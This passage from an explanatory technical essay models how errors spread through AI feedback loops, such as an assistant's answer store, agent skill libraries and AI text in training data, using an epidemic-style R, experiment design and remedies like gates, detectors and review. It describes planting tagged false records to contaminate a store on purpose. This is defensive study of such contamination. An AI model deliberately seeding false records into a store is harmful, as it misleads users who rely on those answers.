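Over five rounds, an R of 1.1 multiplies contamination by 1.1⁵ = 1.61 on average, and an R of 0.9 multiplies it by 0.59. Eight contaminated items would become about 13 at R = 1.1 and about 5 at R = 0.9. With Poisson offspring, the standard deviations of these counts are about 9 and 4, so either loop could easily produce the other's typical result.

Using the counts from every round helps somewhat. The estimate of R is then the total number of offspring divided by the total number of parents. With n parents and an R near one, its standard error is roughly $1/\sqrt{n}$. Eight items followed for five rounds provide about 40 parents, which gives a 95% range of 0.31 in either direction. For an 80% chance of telling R from one at the usual 5% significance level, an experimenter needs about

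$$n = \frac{8}{(R-1)^2}$$

parents. This is 800 for an R of 1.1 or 0.9, and 80,000 for 1.01 or 0.99. Uneven copying makes the numbers larger still.

Gemma4 was a close case of this kind in the five rounds Wu and colleagues ran. If the 153 tasks are treated as independent, its growth per round has a rough 95% range of 0.96 to 1.11.

In principle, longer runs separate the cases much better. After 50 rounds, the average contamination would be 117 times its starting level at an R of 1.1 and 0.5% of that level at an R of 0.9. But the growing loop would often run out of clean items before round 50. Starting many separate lines in clean stores avoids this problem.

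### Forty-five runs with the information of twelve

Repeating an experiment adds less information when the runs share conditions that affect the result. In Chen and colleagues' study, each random seed (the number that fixes a program's random choices) selects the topic and the false value, and five models run on the same seeds. In one set of 45 runs on nine topics, all five models ended with contaminated shares of 64–71% on four topics and 14–20% on the other five.

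The *design effect* is the factor by which such similarities reduce the useful number of runs. With m models per topic and a correlation of ρ between their results, it is

$$1 + (m-1)\rho = 1 + 4 \times 0.69 \approx 3.75$$

The 45 runs therefore carry as much information about the average as 45/3.75 = 12 independent runs. Treating all 45 as independent gave a standard error of 0.056 for the average contaminated share, when it should have been 0.105.

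Differences between topics add much less uncertainty to comparisons between two treatments than to averages, because both treatments use the same topics and most of the topics' influence cancels out. In a larger experiment with 44 topics, the design effect was about 3.6 for averages and 1.14 to 1.47 for comparisons.

A small pilot study can greatly underestimate how much results vary between topics. With three topics, differences between topics seemed to explain 2% of the variation in results, and with nine they explained 69%. The money spent on running five models would have given more precise estimates if it had been spent on more topics. Chen and colleagues calculate that detecting a difference of 30 percentage points in takeover rates requires 44 topics per model, and detecting a difference of 20 points requires 98.

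The average can be misleading when outcomes fall into two clusters. When only one of the ten starting records was false, 10 of Gemma's 20 runs ended in takeover and the other 10 mostly cleared. The mean contaminated share was 46%, although no run ended between 31% and 51%. The median, 44%, was also in this gap, because with an even split it lies halfway between the highest run in the lower cluster and the lowest run in the upper one. Someone who saw only these figures might conclude that the store settles at a moderate level of contamination. Reporting how many runs ended in each cluster and where the clusters lie is more informative.

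### A protocol for one loop

The expenses assistant can serve as a test case, with simulated employees asking the questions. With the same reading and copying rates as before, each week that records stay in the store adds 0.24 to R, so the predicted threshold is a stay of about 4.2 weeks. The experimenter varies the length of stay from two weeks to six.

At each setting, the experimenter plants 200 seeds on 200 different questions, each in its own copy of the store. Every seed contains a wrong value, such as a limit of 47 days, that serves as a tag. A run with the return path cut shows whether the assistant ever produces the tag on its own. Unusual values are easy to trace, but the assistant may be less likely to repeat them than natural mistakes. A second set of seeds should therefore use mistakes the assistant already makes, and the experimenter would subtract the rate at which they appear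 when the return path is cut.

Each round lasts as long as a record is kept. The software removes the seeds after the first round, so only the assistant's own copies can continue the spread and count as parents in the estimate of R. The log records the time, the search results and any tag for every new answer. If the assistant had read several records with the same tag, the estimate divides the credit equally among them. The experimenter can also repeat the question without one of the records to see how often the error still appears, which epidemiologists can't do with an infection.

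After four rounds, three generations of copies have completed their stay, and younger copies don't count as parents. The table compares the expected number of parents with the number needed to distinguish R from 1. The column for uneven copying uses a dispersion k of 0.79, the value for all four models in the communities of 30 assistants.

| Stay in the store | Predicted R | Parents needed | Parents needed if copying is uneven | Parents expected |
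|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 0.48 | 30 | 70 | 160 |
| 3 weeks | 0.72 | 100 | 230 | 320 |
| 4 weeks | 0.96 | 5,000 | 11,000 | 550 |
| 5 weeks | 1.20 | 200 | 450 | 870 |
| 6 weeks | 1.44 | 40 | 95 | 1,300 |

Copies of the same seed aren't independent, so the 95% range for R should come from resampling whole questions with all their copies. The results for individual questions also matter, because errors can spread on some questions even when the average R is below one.

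The experimenter writes down the rule for declaring a threshold before the first run. A threshold lies between two settings if the range for R is entirely below 1 at the shorter stay and entirely above 1 at the longer stay, and a repeat with 200 new questions agrees. A setting whose range includes 1 is undecided. Some extra runs should start with half the relevant records already wrong, since contamination that starts that high might persist even where R is below 1.

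The rule also needs exact cut-offs that the results can reach. Two of Chen and colleagues' tables give different counts, 8 and 10, for the runs out of 220 that fell into the gap between the humps, apparently because one table uses rounded cut-offs. In another test, the team added 148 true records, which capped the contaminated share at 51.6%, while a takeover required 50%. No run reached 50%, and under the planned rule the absence of takeovers would have counted as support for the hypothesis if the team hadn't noticed the cap. In the expenses example, the rule could place the threshold between three and five weeks, but 200 seeds wouldn't be enough to decide the four-week setting.

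## What brings a loop below its threshold

R is a product, so an operator can lower it through any of its factors. If a measure prevents a share b of the copies that would otherwise have formed, R falls to (1 − b)R. This is below one if

$$b > 1 - \frac{1}{R}$$

Epidemiologists use the same formula to calculate the share of a population they need to vaccinate. For the expenses assistant, which has an R of 1.2, the formula gives 17%. It gives 50% at R = 2 and 80% at R = 5.

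| Factor | What an operator can do | What the measure costs |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | Return fewer saved answers per search | Correct answers lose as much reuse as wrong ones |
| Copying | Tell the model to check saved answers against official documents | Slower answers, and less reuse if the model becomes too cautious |
| Admission | Screen new records before storing them | Review work, and good records that the screen rejects |
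| Retention | Delete records sooner | Correct records disappear sooner too |
| Clean inflow | Keep adding verified records | Someone has to write or check them |

The factors multiply, so two small cuts can replace one large one. Cutting reading and copying by 9% each would bring the expenses assistant below the threshold.

In a store of fixed size with random searches, a steady inflow of clean records lowers R by the same formula. If a share a of the new records comes from a verified source, only the rest can be copies, so R falls to (1 − a)R. A single large delivery of clean records lowers the contaminated share but leaves R unchanged, because each contaminated record still produces as many copies as before. If R is above one, the contamination grows back.

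Screening needs more care in such a store, because each new record replaces an old one. If a screen rejects half of all new records at random, the stored ones stay twice as long and searches return them twice as many times, which cancels the benefit. Screening changes R only through the ratio ψ/φ, the share of wrong records that the screen admits divided by the share of right ones.

The formula also assumes that a measure works equally well on all kinds of items. In the earlier example of a store with general and narrow notes, a contaminated general note left 1.5 copies and a contaminated narrow note left 0.3. A filter that catches 80% of contaminated narrow notes and 20% of contaminated general ones would leave R at 1.2, even though 90% of the notes are narrow. A filter that catches 34% of contaminated general notes and no narrow ones would bring R down to 0.99.

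### Blocking one crossing or both

On the web, an error makes two crossings per cycle, from text to models and from models back to text. If measures block a share b₁ of one crossing and b₂ of the other, R is below one when

$$(1-b_1)(1-b_2) < \frac{1}{R^2}$$

With the baseline R of 2.62 from Wang's model, the right-hand side is 0.146. Developers would therefore have to block about 85% of one crossing if they left the other open, or about 62% of each if they blocked both equally. If they blocked half of one crossing, they would still have to block 71% of the other.

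The square root in the formula for R makes the necessary cut in a single rate larger, because R falls only with the square root of that rate. A loop with one kind of item and the same R would need a cut of 62%. An appendix to Wang's paper incorrectly claims that the square root makes the necessary cut smaller.

To reach the threshold by detecting and removing AI text alone, we can solve the formula for the monthly removal rate:

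$$\gamma_D > \frac{\beta_D\,\beta_M}{\gamma_M+\mu_M} - \mu_D = \frac{0.216 \times 0.340}{0.090} - 0.020 = 0.80$$

The baseline rate is 0.099, so removal would have to be eight times as fast. A contaminated collection would have to be clean again after about five weeks on average, rather than the baseline ten months.

Better detectors would do little to bring the loop below its threshold, because only 12% of platforms in Wang's calibration use one. Even perfect detectors on those platforms would lower R only to 2.41. With the assumed detection rate of 85%, R would reach 0.80 only if 94% of platforms used a detector.

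These targets inherit all the assumptions of the model, including a calibration that counts outside growth as transmission and contains no measured copy probability. They also change a lot with the rates:

| Rates | R | Block one crossing | Block both equally | Monthly removal needed (and assumed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 1.10 | 18% | 9% | 0.25 (0.20) |
| Baseline, with $\beta_D$ lowered to match observed growth | 1.95 | 74% | 49% | 0.43 (0.099) |
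| Baseline | 2.62 | 85% | 62% | 0.80 (0.099) |
| Pessimistic | 6.63 | 98% | 85% | 1.74 (0.020) |

Wang also compares six policies in the baseline scenario. Only two bring R below one on their own: filtering based on watermarks (hidden marks in AI text), and training a large enough fraction of models on clean data. Both act on text and models. Limiting models' output lowers R only to 1.17, and limiting the most-used models lowers it to 1.02. By the formula, these values correspond to cuts of about 80% and 85% in a single rate. The two policies fail because the tested range stopped short of the 85.4% cut needed to bring R to one. The ranking therefore depends on the range tested for each policy, and Wang doesn't present it as a measurement of real effects.

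### What detectors can do with text of unknown origin

A developer who screens training data usually doesn't know how much of it is AI text or which model wrote that text. *SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a detector for this situation. It compares new text with a sample known to be older than chatbots, using three measures: the variety of the vocabulary, how often rare word sequences occur, and how much the text's predictability varies across three small language models. All three tend to be lower in AI text. The further a text is from the clean sample, the higher its score.

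The user chooses what share of clean text may trigger a false alarm, and the software sets the cut-off accordingly. With a target of 5% and a simple way of setting the cut-off, the actual false-alarm rate ranged from 0% for news to 21% for legal, clinical and encyclopedic text. The rates moved to between 4.4% and 6.7% when the software set the cut-off using a separate set of 100 clean documents for each subject. However, only the source code in this test was real, and the team produced the other documents from templates, which vary less than real writing.

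Myakala and colleagues report how often a random AI-written document scores higher than a random clean one, but not what share of AI text the detector catches at this cut-off. For generators from model families the detector hadn't used, the AI-written document scored higher 82% to 96% of the time. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, the detector would catch roughly 37% to 79% of AI-written documents at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

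All four values are below the 85% needed at a single crossing, though two are above 62%. If 12% of platforms used a detector that catches 79% of the AI text they receive, it would block only about 9% of all AI text. The detection estimate is very rough because each comparison used 12 clean and 12 generated documents. The generators had at most 135 million parameters, and text from current models may be harder to detect. However, the method is meant for large collections, where errors on single documents partly average out.

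Other detectors may do better, but Myakala and colleagues haven't yet tested any on the same texts. The three detectors used in Graphite's count of online articles each had a false-alarm rate below 2%, but that rate doesn't measure how much AI text they miss. The 85% figure in Wang's calibration comes from a survey of detection methods. If every developer used such a detector at one crossing, R would still be 1.01.

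All these figures are about who wrote a text. A filter based on authorship discards correct AI text along with the errors and can miss an error that a person has retyped.

### Why one gate backfired and another worked

Two experiments with screening at admission seem to have conflicting results. Chen and colleagues' majority-based consistency gate made stores worse when most of their entries were false, while Shang and colleagues' screening procedure improved a coding agent's skill library.

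A gate may help only if its signal is independent of what the loop already contains. The consistency gate relies on the store itself, while the coding agent's new skills must do well on tasks scored by a fixed program.

The explanation is wrong when stated this strictly, because the consistency gate helped or did no harm in mostly clean stores. Suppose a search picks eight records at random from a large store. If 10% of the store is false, most of the eight records are true in 99.5% of searches, and most are false in 0.04%. The gate then admits nearly every right answer and almost no wrong ones. If 90% of the store is false, the two percentages swap.

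In a clean store, the gate brings R close to zero because a lone false record is never in the majority. But the gate also makes the loop copy the majority, so once most records are wrong, the loop can stay contaminated even at an R of zero. An operator who measured only R would therefore overrate the gate.

A gate has to admit a larger share of right records than of wrong ones at the contamination level where it operates. An independent signal helps because it keeps these shares from getting worse as contamination grows. Independence alone isn't enough, since a coin toss is independent of the store but admits right and wrong records at the same rate.

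Another result from Chen and colleagues fits this version. Giving the agent an extra line with its own previous answer helped when the store was mostly clean but had no consistent effect when the store was mostly false.

The skill experiment fits too, but less clearly. Removing the more independent check, the trial on separate tasks, hurt performance more than removing the language model's review, which partly checks whether a new skill contradicts existing ones. But the difference was three tasks out of 50. The trial also isn't fully independent, because it tests a new skill together with the current library, so a good skill can fail if it conflicts with a faulty one. Shang and colleagues didn't try their procedure on a library that was already mostly faulty, which is where the consistency gate failed.

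A direct test would run three gates in copies of the same store, with 90% of the records false at the start. One gate follows the majority of retrieved records. Another follows an outside source that judges answers correctly 80% of the time, whatever the store contains. The third rejects answers at random, at the same rate as the outside source, to control for the store growing more slowly. The explanation predicts that only the outside source reduces takeovers. It would be refuted if the majority gate did equally well, or if the outside source did no better than random rejection. Repeating the test with a mostly faulty skill library would show whether the result depends on what the loop stores.

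### Cleaning up after contamination has spread

Removing seeds doesn't change R. In the earlier example of a store of 1,000 answers, stopping a steady supply of seeds clears out the wrong answers when R = 0.9. When R = 1.1, it hardly changes their number, because the copies sustain themselves, as Qwen3's contaminated tools did. Removing seeds can still help in the first rounds, when there are only one or two copies and they may die out by chance.

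After a sudden takeover, bringing R back below one may not be enough. In the earlier model where pairs of contaminated items reinforce each other (B = 2.5), contamination takes over a clean store when R passes one, but a contaminated store clears only when R falls below about 0.66. Suppose R rose from 0.95 to 1.05 because the assistant began to read more records per search. Undoing that change would return R to 0.95 but leave 59% of the store wrong. The formula 1 − 1/R gives a required cut in R of 5%, but clearing the store by lowering R alone takes a cut of 37%.

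It matters which factor the operator cuts. A warning that only makes the model more careful about single records lowers R and leaves B as it was. Screening or earlier deletion removes copies however they arose, so it lowers both. In this model, contamination can persist only if

$$\frac{(R+B)^2}{4B} > 1$$

The left-hand side is the largest number of copies per contaminated item across all contaminated shares. At R = 1.05 it is 1.26, so a measure that lowers R and B by the same proportion needs to lower them by only 21%.

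The operator can also combine a smaller cut in R with correcting many records at once, to get below the boundary share:

| R after the cut | Contaminated share | Boundary share | Wrong records to correct at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 57% | 7% | 88% |
| 0.75 | 50% | 20% | 60% |
| 0.70 | 46% | 26% | 43% |
| Below 0.66 | falls to 0% | none | none |

An append-only store rules out such corrections. Chen and colleagues calculate that a fixed number of verified records has a lasting effect if added at the start of a run, but if they are added at the end, their effect shrinks to nothing as the run gets longer. They conclude that only forgetting and records from outside the loop can work in the long run. Forgetting would mean giving up the append-only design.

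### What the remedies cost

Measures that act on reading or retention affect right and wrong records alike. Deleting the expenses assistant's answers after an average of four weeks instead of five would lower R to 0.96, but it would also leave a fifth fewer correct answers in the store for the assistant to reuse.

Human review can be more selective, but it takes time. Suppose the assistant writes 500 answers a week and a reviewer recognises 90% of errors. To prevent 17% of copies, the reviewer has to check about 19% of new answers before the software stores them. At two minutes each, this takes about three hours a week. If R were 6.9, the reviewer would have to check 95% of the answers, which would take 16 hours. A reviewer who recognised fewer than 85% of errors couldn't bring that loop below its threshold even by checking every answer.

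Automatic tests take extra computation. Shang and colleagues count up to 14 tests of skill combinations per round, each averaged over three runs. If every run covers all 14 separate tasks, that makes up to 588 attempts per round, on top of the trials of single skills. The smaller library offsets some of this later. In the last round, the agent processed 0.94 million tokens per attempt, compared with 1.19 million with the unscreened library. The screen also rejects some useful skills. In the second round, the agent with the screened library solved one task fewer.

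A consistency gate can become especially likely to reject good records when facts change. If the company extends its expenses deadline from 30 days to 45, most stored answers still give the old limit, so the gate rejects new answers that correctly say 45.

Removing too much text can also harm a model directly. Myakala and colleagues mixed eight invented facts into a small text collection that was 70% contaminated, removed the highest-scoring pieces and trained a small model on the rest. Removing up to 60% of the pieces didn't change how many facts the model learned. At 75%, it learned two fewer because the filter had started to remove the texts that contained them. The contamination hadn't stopped the model from learning the facts, so this test couldn't show a benefit from filtering.

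Their detector is also slow. On a single processor core, the three language models needed roughly 3,700 to 7,000 hours per billion tokens. Running them only on borderline text saved about 62%. Graphics processors would presumably be much faster, but the team had none to test.

A detector that looks for a limited vocabulary may wrongly flag plain-language texts and the writing of non-native speakers more often than other writing. Myakala and colleagues didn't test either kind of writing, and they warn that both are already scarce in training data.
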